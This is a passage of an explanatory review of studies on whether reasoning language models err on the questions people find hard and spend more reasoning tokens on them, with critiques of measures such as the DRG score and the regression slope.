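In the studies that have measured it, errors follow human difficulty only slightly more closely, if at all, when a model reasons longer. Longer reasoning corrects many errors on questions that people find easy, which should bring a model's errors closer to the human pattern. But it also lets models solve questions that most people get wrong, which has the opposite effect. The most direct test is the Korean exam study by Park and colleagues.

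### The Korean exam with and without reasoning

Park and colleagues tested 34 families of models. With reasoning off, the prompt told the model to give only the final answer. With reasoning on, it asked the model to solve the problem, in many cases at several effort levels. OpenAI's models show how much this changed the scores:

| Model | Answer only | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
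| GPT-5 Nano | 1.2% | 29.8% | 54.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0% | 62.2% | 76.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 82.9% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.8% | 73.7% | 90.0% | 93.2% |

The researchers sorted the 339 questions into three tiers by the share of examinees who missed them. The next table gives average accuracy across models. The last column shows what share of the errors made with reasoning off disappeared with reasoning on.

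| Tier | Examinees who missed it | Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0–50% | 148 | 45.7% | 83.0% | 37.3 | 69% |
| Medium | 51–75% | 113 | 32.5% | 69.7% | 37.2 | 55% |
| Hard | 76–100% | 78 | 25.3% | 58.6% | 33.3 | 45% |

Park and colleagues report that the gain peaks at moderate difficulty, but it is only slightly larger there than at other levels. The easy and medium tiers gained equally here. On the 136 questions that never had answer options, the gains were 35, 39 and 33 points across the three difficulty tiers.

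The odds of a wrong answer fell by a factor of 5.8 on easy questions, 4.8 on medium ones and 4.2 on hard ones. An even rise in ability would have reduced the odds by the same factor in every tier, so the remaining errors are somewhat more concentrated in hard questions. This evidence is modest because averaging over models with very different scores can distort such factors.

Across individual questions, however, the examinees' error rate explained less of the variation in model accuracy with reasoning on than with it off. Turning reasoning on also slightly widened the gap between the easy and hard tiers, from 20 points to 24. Accuracy must therefore have come to vary more between questions for reasons unrelated to how hard people found them.

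Question length may be one such reason. Park and colleagues ran a regression with five features of each question and measured how much of the variation each feature explained that the other four did not. The share explained only by the examinees' error rate rose from 8.1% to 10.8% when reasoning was on. They call error rate the only feature whose unique share grew, but their figures show a larger rise for question length, from 3.8% to 9.1%.

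### Three patterns of error

To compare models, the researchers plotted each model's error rate on every question against the examinees' error rate and fitted a straight line:

model's error rate = intercept + slope × examinees' error rate

A slope of 1 means the model's error rate rises point for point with the examinees', and a slope of 0 means it doesn't rise with theirs.

| Model | Slope, reasoning off | Slope, reasoning on | Same model weights? |
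|---|---|---|---|
| HCX-Seed-Omni-8B | 0.25 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.44 | 0.88 | No |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.63 | 0.84 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.32 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.74 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.18 | 0.01 | Yes |

Park and colleagues describe three regimes. In the "no-reasoning" regime, a model fails on almost every question, so its error rate barely changes with difficulty. In the "human-aligned" regime, its error rate rises with difficulty roughly as the examinees' does, but is higher. In the "below-cohort" regime, the model makes fewer errors than the examinees at every level of difficulty, and its error rate again barely changes. Reasoning moves weak models from the first regime to the second, and frontier models from the second to the third.

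The exact numbers may be unreliable. A least-squares line must pass through the average of the data, but the published line for Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning has a slope of 0.01 and an intercept of −3.8, so it predicts an error rate below zero on every question. GPT-5.1's line has an intercept of −9.4 and never rises above 4.6%, although the model missed 6.8% of the questions at high effort.

The starting slope for Qwen3-VL-2B is also hard to reconcile with its score. With reasoning off, the model answered 1.2% of the questions correctly, or about four. Even if all four were in the easy tier, it would have missed 97% of the easy tier and 100% of the hard tier, a gap of 3 points. A slope of 0.44 implies a gap of at least 11 points. The regression may use a different baseline run.

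The general direction is easier to believe, because it follows almost entirely from the models' overall scores. Errors can rise steeply with human difficulty only in a model with a middling score, because a model that fails or solves almost every question has a similar error rate at every difficulty.

### Two kinds of flat line

The slope therefore measures difficulty concordance poorly near either end of the scale. Suppose 30% of people miss each question in an easy set and 80% miss each question in a hard set. The error rates below are invented.

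| Model | Misses on easy set | Misses on hard set | Slope | Errors on hard set per error on easy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails nearly everything | 97% | 99% | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| Solves nearly everything, slips on hard questions | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.04 | 5 |
| Solves nearly everything, slips at random | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0 | 1 |

The first two models have the same slope, but knowing that a question is hard barely helps a user predict whether the first model will fail it, while the second is five times as likely to fail when the question is hard. The second and third models have almost the same slope, although the second fits human expectations much better.

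Reasoning lowers GPT-5.1's slope from 0.74 to 0.14, but it also removes most of the model's errors. The slope can't show whether the remaining errors fall on hard questions, so the drop doesn't by itself mean that the model's errors have become less like human errors.

### A score for where the gains fall

Park and colleagues also propose a measure called Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain, or DRG. It starts by counting how often a model does worse than the examinees. Within a tier, let W be the number of questions on which the model's error rate is higher than the examinees', and B the number on which it is lower. The "sub-cohort fraction" is:

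SCF = W / (W + B)

DRG compares how far this fraction falls in the hard and easy tiers when reasoning goes on:

DRG = (SCF_hard,off − SCF_hard,on) − (SCF_easy,off − SCF_easy,on)

A positive score means that reasoning closed more of the gap with the examinees on hard questions than on easy ones. The paper explains the formula the same way, but elsewhere it treats a positive score as a sign that the model fails where people fail. In its opening figure, a model that misses the hard questions scores +18 and a model that misses the easy ones scores −4.

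The formula can give the opposite result. Take a model that gets everything wrong with reasoning off. It does worse than the examinees on every question, so both "off" fractions are 100%, and the formula reduces to:

DRG = SCF_easy,on − SCF_hard,on

Such a model scores positive if, after reasoning, it falls short of the examinees more often on easy questions than on hard ones. Suppose Models A and B from the ten-question example in the first section both started from zero. Five of those questions are easy and two are hard. With reasoning on, Model A solves all the easy questions and misses both hard ones, so its DRG is 0 − 100, or −100 points. Model B misses three of the five easy questions and solves both hard ones, so its DRG is 60 − 0, or +60 points. Model A scores far lower even though its errors follow human difficulty more closely.

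Real results show the same pattern. Across 17 families that started from answer-only prompts, a higher DRG went with a flatter relation between a model's errors and human difficulty (DRG had a correlation of −0.81 with the change in slope).

The measure also makes it easier for a model to beat examinees on hard questions. The researchers ran many of the models five times. If 85% of examinees miss a question, a model beats them with one right answer in five runs, but if only 10% miss it, one wrong answer puts the model behind. A model that is wrong 40% of the time on every question would therefore beat the examinees throughout the hard tier and do worse than them on the easiest questions. This may help explain why most families' scores lie between −7 and +30.

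DRG is even less informative about where a model's errors end up if the model already solves some questions without reasoning. Suppose that with reasoning off, a model falls short of the examinees on 80% of easy questions and 100% of hard ones. With reasoning on, those shares drop to 10% and 20%. Its DRG is +10, but it still falls short twice as often on hard questions as on easy ones.

This complicates the comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which had nearly equal scores at high effort but DRGs of −4.0 and +18.0. Both could already solve some questions at the minimal setting they started from. The difference in DRG shows that reasoning helped them on different questions, but not which model's remaining errors are more predictable. Park and colleagues also compare Claude Sonnet 4 (−4.0) with Sonnet 4.5 (+24.3) and describe the two models' accuracy as comparable, although their best scores were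 31.9% and 49.3%, respectively.

### Does the pattern change after reasoning is on?

Among model families with several effort levels, DRG at the lowest level with reasoning on correlated at 0.94 with DRG at the highest. Park and colleagues conclude that turning reasoning on largely determines where the gains occur, and that raising the budget further barely changes where they occur.

Some of that correlation is built in, because both values use the same results with reasoning off. It would also stay high if every family's DRG moved by a similar amount. But the finding fits the scores, since GPT-5 gained 75 points between answering immediately and low effort and only 11 between low and high, so the later steps had much less room to change the pattern. High effort should score better than low effort, but there is little reason to expect its errors to be easier to predict.

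### Reversals on single questions

On some questions, reasoning pushed the errors further from the human pattern, which the averages don't show. The clearest gains came on 23 questions that at least 93% of examinees missed. Qwen3-VL-32B solved none of them when it had to answer immediately and nine when it could write out its working. Qwen3-VL-8B, a quarter of the size, solved six when it could do the same. On a probability question that 96.4% of examinees missed, the larger model immediately answered "13". A reasoning-trained version of the smaller model wrote about 9,600 tokens and reached the right answer, 191, in all five runs.

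Park and colleagues also checked whether models did worse with reasoning on for any of the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of examinees missed. They counted the questions that a model usually got right with reasoning off and usually got wrong with it on, and found 11 for Qwen3-VL-32B, seven for Qwen3-30B-A3B and four for GPT-OSS-120B.

For the two Qwen models, turning reasoning on meant switching to a separately trained version. When the researchers kept the weights the same and changed only the prompt, both counts fell to three. Three is still a noticeable loss for Qwen3-VL-32B, which solved only about 22 of the 339 questions when it answered immediately.

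The 11 losses seem to come from comparing shorter working with longer working, and probably not from a comparison with immediate answers. In three published examples, the "off" version of Qwen3-VL-32B used roughly 950, 1,000 and 3,600 tokens, while its answer-only runs averaged five tokens, or about 1,700 for the whole set of questions. Comparing shorter with longer working is closer to what a change of budget does, but the two versions also have different weights, which could have caused the errors.

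### What else differs between "off" and "on"

With reasoning "off", most models answered in a few tokens. GPT-5.1 averaged 13 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 7. Examinees have 100 minutes for a paper of 30 questions and can write out their working, so the models' baseline resembles doing the exam in one's head. The large gains show that written working helps, but they are much weaker evidence that a larger budget helps a model that already has some.

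For other models, turning reasoning "off" did not fully stop it. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 1,839 tokens and scored 74.9% when told to give only the answer. When asked to solve the problem, it averaged 3,552 tokens and scored 67.6%. o4-mini scored 73.2% with nine recorded tokens. The count was probably that low because it left out the model's hidden reasoning. The researchers excluded o4-mini from the DRG analysis.

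Eight of the 34 model families used different weights when reasoning was on, including the Qwen3-VL-2B model whose slope doubled. Park and colleagues recalculated DRG for those eight with the weights fixed. Five stayed in the same category (high, middle or low). Kanana-2's DRG changed the most, from +0.8 to −16.6.

The exam's format also affects the tiers. Examinees had answer options on 111 of the 148 easy questions but only nine of the 78 hard ones, so some questions may be in the easy tier partly because people could guess. For example, if 50% of examinees can't solve a question but a fifth of them guess correctly, only 40% miss it. However, the questions that never had options show a similar pattern of gains across tiers, and DRG on those questions alone had a correlation of 0.72 with DRG on the full set.

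The exam papers are public, so models may have seen them in training. GPT-5's training data ended around September 2024, before the November 2024 exam, and its accuracy didn't drop on that exam. This is evidence against simple memorisation of answers, but from only one year's exam. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also have memorised worked solutions that it recalls only when it reasons at length.

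### Dutch word puzzles at two settings

*The Shared Word* allows a similar comparison on a task that depends on vocabulary instead of mathematics. Each of its 200 puzzles gives three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word. For example, a football coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog and a legal profession all point to "advocaat". The study ran two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Sol, with no reasoning and at max effort.

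| People who solved it | Puzzles | Luna, none | Luna, max | Sol, none | Sol, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 43 | 34.9% | 63.2% | 46.5% | 72.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 44.0% | 72.0% | 63.5% | 90.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 75.8% | 93.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 57 | 72.2% | 93.3% | 87.4% | 95.3% |

With longer reasoning, both models gained most, in percentage points, on puzzles that few or no people solved. The correlation between a model's errors and the number of people who failed each puzzle fell from 0.29 to 0.28 for Luna and from 0.32 to 0.24 for Sol, so by this measure the errors didn't follow human difficulty more closely.

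Correlations tend to shrink as errors become rare, so the odds of failing are also worth comparing. Without reasoning, Luna's odds of failing were 4.8 times as high on puzzles that nobody solved as on those that everyone solved. At max effort, they were 8.1 times as high. For Sol, the ratio changed little, from 8.0 to 7.7. The evidence for Luna is thin, because it failed only about four of the 57 easiest puzzles at max effort. The difficulty groups are also rough, because they rest on three human answers per puzzle.

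Some of the errors at max effort have little to do with how hard the word is to find. In one run through the puzzles, 17 of Luna's 47 initial errors and seven of Sol's 28 were blank answers. The models had mostly gone over the same candidate answers until they ran out of tokens.

### Word puzzles that compare models

Other studies of puzzles and human difficulty are easy to mistake for tests of the reasoning-token budget. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. Solvers find as many words as they can using only seven given letters, and every word must include one particular letter. For each word, the newspaper's site shows how many of 10,000 solvers found it.

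Tuck and Verma tested budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, with reasoning on and off. But they report the correlation with human difficulty only at each model's best budget, so readers can't tell from these results whether a larger budget changed it. The correlations were 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-5 Mini and 0.28 to 0.36 for five Qwen3 models. Among the four Qwen3 models with a standard architecture, the correlation stayed between 0.28 and 0.30, even though the largest model scored 83% higher than the smallest.

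The models nearly always missed some common words. About 91% of people found "data", but it was absent from 94% of the models' lists across all models and budgets. Most of the 39 combinations of model and setting used weak Qwen3 models, which partly explains this. But even if every success came from Claude and GPT-5 Mini, they would have found "data" only about a quarter of the time, whereas at their best settings they found 57% and 68% of all words, respectively. Tuck and Verma suspect that models avoid words with unusual letter patterns. The human figures may also be somewhat high because solvers could use hints.

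Two studies from 2024 used Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups. *LLMs as Method Actors* (2024) tested GPT-4o and o1-preview and found that puzzles easy for people tended to be easy for the models. o1-preview solved 72% to 87% of the puzzles perfectly, depending on the prompt, compared with 60% for expert players in an earlier study. *NYT-Connections* (2024) found that prompting GPT-4 to think step by step didn't consistently help as puzzles got harder, and that a plain prompt often did better on the hardest ones. Neither study shows what happens when a reasoning model gets a larger budget, because the first compares models and prompts, and the second tested a model that wasn't trained to reason.

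The strongest contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models comes from a study of program code. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, asked models to predict the output of short programs, many of them deliberately hard to read, and compared the results with those of 50 students. The correlation between model and student accuracy was 0.30 to 0.47 for four reasoning models and 0.02 to 0.10 for three non-reasoning models. This difference may not be due to reasoning, because the models also differ in size and training. The highest correlation also belongs to Phi-4 Mini, which solved only 3% to 6% of the tasks, too few to show much about where a capable model would fail.

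*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* reports a higher correlation, 0.67, between human accuracy and the share of models that solved each problem. It doesn't compare this with the correlation when reasoning is turned off.

### One model at three effort levels

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* has the cleanest comparison of budgets. GPT-OSS-120B attempted the same 400 coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 ten times each at low, medium and high effort. The weights stayed the same and the model could reason at every level, so the study avoids the two largest problems with the Korean comparison.

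The model's score rose from 25% at low effort to 72% at high, passing the human average of about 60%. But the correlation between its success rates and people's across puzzles barely changed, staying between 0.30 and 0.34 at every effort level. A second model, Qwen3.5-27B, fell in the same range. The margins of error run from 0.20 to 0.44, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed, but nothing suggests that the model's errors moved much closer to the human pattern as its score rose.

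The models agreed more with each other than with people, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.82. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found something similar in more than 20 models' estimates of how hard questions were for students. The estimates converged with each other instead of with the students' actual results.

Higher effort did change the kinds of wrong answers. The researchers took a program that solves each puzzle correctly and searched for small edits that would make it produce a given wrong answer. They found such edits for about half of people's errors and 54% to 63% of GPT-OSS-120B's. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red. A frequent human mistake was to colour the rightmost shape instead, a simpler rule that fits only two of the three examples.

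The model also tended to settle on rules that were too simple, though less so at higher effort. The programs produced for its wrong answers were shorter than those the same method produced for correct answers, by 29% at low effort, 23% at medium and 19% at high.

The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the model's errors from human errors on the same puzzle. On errors from low and medium effort, the classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On errors from high effort, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, which wasn't reliably better than guessing. At high effort, the model's mistakes looked more like people's, but it still tended to make them on different puzzles than people did.

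## Do models spend more tokens on questions people find hard?

Models usually write more reasoning tokens on the kinds of question that take people longer to answer, although the correlation is much weaker for individual questions. Within a single model, longer reasoning also tends to accompany wrong answers, mostly because hard questions cause both. Token count is therefore better treated as a sign of difficulty than as a cause of success or failure.

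### Human time and model tokens

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared people and reasoning models on the same problems from seven categories. The researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's running time depends more on its hardware than on the problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models, and the coloured-grid puzzles from ARC were the most demanding.

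Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the main results for DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between tokens and human response times averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind and was 0.97 across the averages for the seven kinds. The higher figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it rests on only seven points, and a sum and a grid puzzle differ so much that almost any measure of effort would rank them the same way. The 0.57 is a better guide to whether token counts can identify the harder of two similar problems. At that correlation, tokens account for about a third of the variation in people's times.

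The match also appears in problems that give few outward signs of how hard they are. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* uses short stories with the middle missing. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. The correct answer is the phone. Each of the 120 participants answered 40 of the 160 problems.

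People take longer over longer texts, and the correlation between length and response time was 0.67. The study therefore removes the effect of length before comparing people with models. After this adjustment, the correlation between token counts and human response times for reasoning models ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when prompted to think step by step. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, reached 0.33, but the difference could be due to chance. Some of the match between models and people may therefore not require training a model to reason.

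The correlation is loose partly because of noise, since a single attempt by a model can be unusually long or short. With random sampling turned on and 25 attempts averaged per problem, the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B rose from 0.41 to 0.55. But noise doesn't explain most of the mismatch with human times. Even GPT-OSS-120B accounted for only 35% of the variation in human times that a perfect predictor could have explained.

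### Kinds of question and single questions

Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, shows how much the correlation depends on averaging. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and, in each pair, chose the post more likely to break a hate speech policy. These choices have no right answers, so the task can't link tokens to accuracy, but Davidson set their difficulty in advance. A choice is easy if only one post contains a severe slur, and harder if both contain the same slur, because the solver then has to weigh other things, such as the topic and the replies.

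When the slurs were the same, people took about 31% longer, and six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, wrote 51% to 306% more tokens.

| How Davidson grouped the pairs | Groups | Correlation of tokens with human time | Highest correlation the noise allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | About 27,000 single pairs | 0.15 to 0.19 | Not estimated |
| By slurs, topics and users' identities | 4,284 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.43 |
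| By slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.88 |
| By slurs alone | 28 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.99 |

Every row uses the same decisions. Only one person judged each pair, and that person might have been a slow reader or briefly distracted. Averaging over many similar pairs removes these accidents and leaves the effect of the posts. The pairs have to be similar, because the correlation stayed at 0.14 to 0.19 when Davidson grouped them at random. Token counts are therefore a good guide to which kinds of decision people find slow, but they only weakly predict how long one person will take over a single decision.

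Token counts may still help to choose cases for human review. On the 20% of pairs where a model reasoned most, it made the same choice as the participant 51% to 63% of the time, little better than chance. On the 20% where it reasoned least, they agreed 75% to 95% of the time.

### What makes o1 write more

A model can also write more for reasons that have little to do with human difficulty. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview on simple text tasks. They reasoned that language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, so a model might produce probable text more easily even when the task is purely mechanical.

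One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "hello" becomes "uryyb". The decoding steps are the same whatever the message says, but o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% when the answer was very improbable text to 92% when it was very probable. Accuracy also depended on the answer's probability when the model decoded Pig Latin, reversed a list of words, or swapped articles with the words before them. In all four tasks, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

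People might show some of the same pattern, since anyone who has decoded half of a familiar word can guess the rest. McCoy and colleagues didn't test people, but their comparison of common and rare versions of a task is harder to explain this way. Shifting letters by 13 is common on the internet and shifting them by 12 is rare, although a person with pencil and paper would find them about equally tedious. Similarly, acronyms normally use the first letter of each word, and the rare version of the acronym task used the second.

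On acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, and its scores on the two ciphers were also nearly identical. But it used far more tokens on the rare version of both tasks. (The caption to the chart of these token counts swaps the two versions.) In the other three pairs of tasks, which included sorting words, the token counts were almost the same.

Token counts can therefore show that a task took extra work even when the model's score is perfect. McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder and confirmed that near-perfect scores had masked some differences. When every word in the list began with "i", o1-preview did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order, although it had done about equally well at both on the easier lists.

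The researchers suggest two ways probability could affect a reasoning model. The model might favor likely text as it writes each step, or it might consider several lines of reasoning and choose the one with the most plausible answer. They couldn't test either idea because OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought. Either way, long reasoning from o1-preview was a sign that the question was hard or unfamiliar for the model, though people may find the same question routine.

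### Do the extra tokens do anything?

The correlation with human times could arise even if the extra tokens didn't help models solve the problems. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that models have learned from examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions. A model could then write more whenever a problem resembles the hard ones it has seen.

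To test this, they varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on six of the tasks that de Varda and colleagues had used, from no written reasoning to high effort. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. They also compared one-digit and two-digit sums in a set of 12 problems. People took longer on the two-digit sums, but the model used about the same number of tokens on both.

The accuracy result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model may write more on harder problems but could still solve them without writing, especially if the problems are easy for it. The same model improved greatly with higher effort on the grid puzzles in the previous section. Whether the tokens help depends on the task, and tasks that suit a timed experiment with volunteers are often easy for a recent model.

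Hu and Wang tested whether a higher effort level makes a model's token use track human times more closely. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven kinds of problem, leaving out the grid puzzles. The correlation across kinds was 0.89 at every level, and the average correlation within kinds barely changed. They conclude that a model learns during training how to divide its effort among problems, and that the effort level sets only an upper limit.

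But the effort level hardly changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, they used about as many tokens at high effort as at low. Hu and Wang note that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if effort doesn't change the length of the reasoning. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, with only 12 combinations of model and task to compare. So it remains unclear whether a larger budget would change the correlation on problems where models use the extra tokens.

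Their arithmetic results are more informative. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without carrying, two numbers with three, and one digit with two. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, although some differences were too small to be reliable. Carrying clearly slowed people down when the sum was written in digits, but not when it was written in words. GPT-OSS-120B also used significantly more tokens for carrying when the sum was in digits, but the effect was weak when it was in words. The model wouldn't show this pattern if it simply wrote more when a question looked longer.

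Hu and Wang also cite an earlier experiment that counts against the idea that models match human times merely by copying long solutions. Small models trained to imitate a reasoning model's written working still produced long reasoning, but its length followed human times less closely. The average correlation was 0.34 for the imitators and 0.64 for the models they imitated, which had learned through reinforcement learning.

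De Varda and colleagues claim only that models and people divide their effort similarly across problems. Models and people could spend similar effort on a problem, or make similar errors, and still solve it in different ways.

### Why long reasoning looks harmful

If hard questions cause both longer reasoning and more errors, longer reasoning will be correlated with errors even when it helps the model answer correctly. In the invented figures below, a model does better on each of two questions when it has a larger budget.

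| Question | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1,000 tokens, 90% right | 2,000 tokens, 95% right |
| Harder | 4,000 tokens, 30% right | 8,000 tokens, 40% right |

Comparing the two budgets on the same question leads to the correct conclusion here, that the model should reason more. Looking only at the larger budget could suggest the opposite, because accuracy falls from 95% at 2,000 tokens to 40% at 8,000.

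Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, tried to remove this effect from real results. They ran o1-mini and o3-mini on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems rated by difficulty. The models generally used more tokens on problems with higher ratings. Exceptions included geometry, where they used more tokens on the third of four difficulty tiers than on the hardest. They also used more tokens on discrete mathematics than on algebra and calculus.

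The researchers then estimated how accuracy changed with the number of tokens used among problems of the same difficulty tier and subject. For every additional 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 3.16 percentage points lower for o1-mini, 1.96 points lower for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 points lower for o3-mini at high effort. The results were similar when they used the dataset's finer difficulty ratings.

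These declines don't show that extra tokens cause errors. Problems with the same rating can differ greatly in difficulty for a particular model, and the model will probably write more on the harder ones. The token limit may also contribute to the declines. Ballon and colleagues capped o1-mini and medium-effort o3-mini at 25,000 tokens, so any attempt cut off at that limit would have counted as both very long and wrong.

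The paper offers two explanations for the link between longer reasoning and lower accuracy. Models may reason longer on problems they can't solve, or longer reasoning may give them more chances to make a mistake. The comparison of effort levels favours the first. At high effort, o3-mini used at least twice as many tokens as at medium effort, including on problems it could already solve, and its accuracy rose by about 4%. If the extra tokens did more harm than good, its accuracy should have fallen.

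The smaller decline at high effort is also partly an effect of scale. If a model doubled its tokens on every problem and gave the same answers, the decline per 1,000 tokens would be half as large. Halving the medium-effort figure of 1.96 gives 0.98, which is close to the 0.81 that Ballon and colleagues found at high effort. They attribute most of the difference to longer reasoning rather than to better use of each token.

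Medium-effort o3-mini was more accurate than o1-mini while using a similar number of tokens, so a better model can get more from the same amount of reasoning. Comparing token counts across models is therefore a poor way to judge which one reasons better, or to predict what a larger budget would do for either.

### The same puzzle, right and wrong

Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same question controls for difficulty more strictly. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) makes this comparison for people and models on grid puzzles from ARC. Before any adjustment, the models' reasoning was about 2.2 times as long on failed attempts as on successful ones. People spent about 8% less time on failed attempts, apparently because they gave up on some puzzles.

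Part of that contrast could arise because models failed harder puzzles. Adjusting for which puzzle each attempt was on reduced the contrast but left most of it. Errors still lengthened the models' attempts relative to people's by a factor of about 1.9.

DeepSeek-V3 also produced longer outputs when it was wrong, but its output length had almost no correlation with how long people took across puzzles (−0.05). An unusually long chain of thought therefore gives a user some reason to doubt the answer, even if the question looks easy.

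Comparing attempts at the same question still doesn't show whether long reasoning causes wrong answers. A model that has made a mistake may keep checking and restarting because nothing works, in which case the failure causes the length. Cutting that attempt short would use fewer tokens but wouldn't produce the right answer. To find out whether longer reasoning helps, testers have to change the budget while keeping the questions the same. In the abductive study, for example, raising the effort level improved accuracy on the hardest third of the problems, even though long reasoning is usually a sign of difficulty.

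### When effort does not follow difficulty

So far, models have mostly spent more tokens on harder questions. One exception was Apple's puzzles, where models wrote less on the largest ones than on somewhat smaller ones. Another comes from *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, by Zhang and colleagues, which applies the principle that a task made of two separate parts should take about as many tokens as the two parts done separately, added together.

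The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 breaks this principle. The model used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result. The second task includes the first, so it is fairly clear which is harder, as it is with Yang and colleagues' paired questions.

Zhang and colleagues also trained small models on examples in which the reasoning for a combined question was about as long as the reasoning for its parts put together. This training reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's departure from the principle by 40.5% and improved its accuracy on all six mathematics and science tests. This suggests that the uneven effort comes partly from training and that developers can reduce it. The evidence is limited because the benchmark starts from only 40 tasks and the researchers didn't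 test any proprietary models.

These results are compatible with the correlations with human time. A correlation over a hundred varied problems depends mostly on large differences between them, so it can stay high even if the model spends more tokens on the easier problem in many pairs of similar difficulty.

### One budget for a whole exam

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V4, on exams with a single token budget, so tokens spent on one question were no longer available for the others. In all the studies above, each question had its own budget. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 problems from the easier half of Omni-MATH's difficulty scale. The model saw all the questions and their point values at the start, and could answer them in any order or skip some.

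The table shows the correlation between the number of tokens models used on a question and three features of that question, averaged over the models. The correlations with difficulty are adjusted for position in the exam, and those with position are adjusted for difficulty.

| Feature of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
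| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Points available | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

On short exams, the models used more tokens on harder questions. As the exams got longer, this relationship weakened, and a question's position in the list mattered much more. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used fewer and fewer tokens on the later ones. How many points a question was worth had almost no effect on the number of tokens used.

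Fan and colleagues infer that models use more tokens once they are working on a hard question, but don't set aside more of the budget for hard questions in advance. Some of the decline from 0.33 to 0.11 probably occurs because models run out of tokens. On the 20-question exams, the five smaller models used no tokens on about half of the questions, so any hard questions among those received no extra effort. The token counts per question are also approximate, because the researchers had to divide one continuous chain of thought using its mentions of question numbers.

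The models' choices wasted tokens and lowered their scores, though. Fan and colleagues tested each model on every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens per question, to find out which ones it could solve. In one set of 10-question exams, 32% of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed when tested separately. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the fewest points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still mostly followed the printed order and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

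Telling the models to plan helped them reach more of the exam. In the longest exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on 54% of the questions, up from 40%. But they spread their tokens more evenly instead of spending more on the questions that were worth more or that they could solve. Models also tended to work in order in a second test, where they had to predict the output of short Python functions.

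Fan and colleagues did not give the exams to people, so the results don't show whether students would divide their time better. They compared the shared budget with asking each question separately and giving it an equal share of the tokens. On 5-question exams, scores were an average of 2.6 points higher with the shared budget. On 20-question exams, every model scored lower with the shared budget, by an average of 5 points. Poor budgeting may not account for the whole loss, because separate prompts also stop the questions from interfering with one another. Still, someone with a long list of problems would do better to submit them one at a time.

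## When does longer reasoning spoil an easy question?

Longer reasoning on an easy question usually wastes tokens and leaves the answer unchanged. Accuracy drops most clearly when the question contains irrelevant material or resembles a much harder famous problem. On these questions, some models answer correctly at once but wrongly after long reasoning, while the accuracy of others barely changes.

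### Wasted tokens and lost answers

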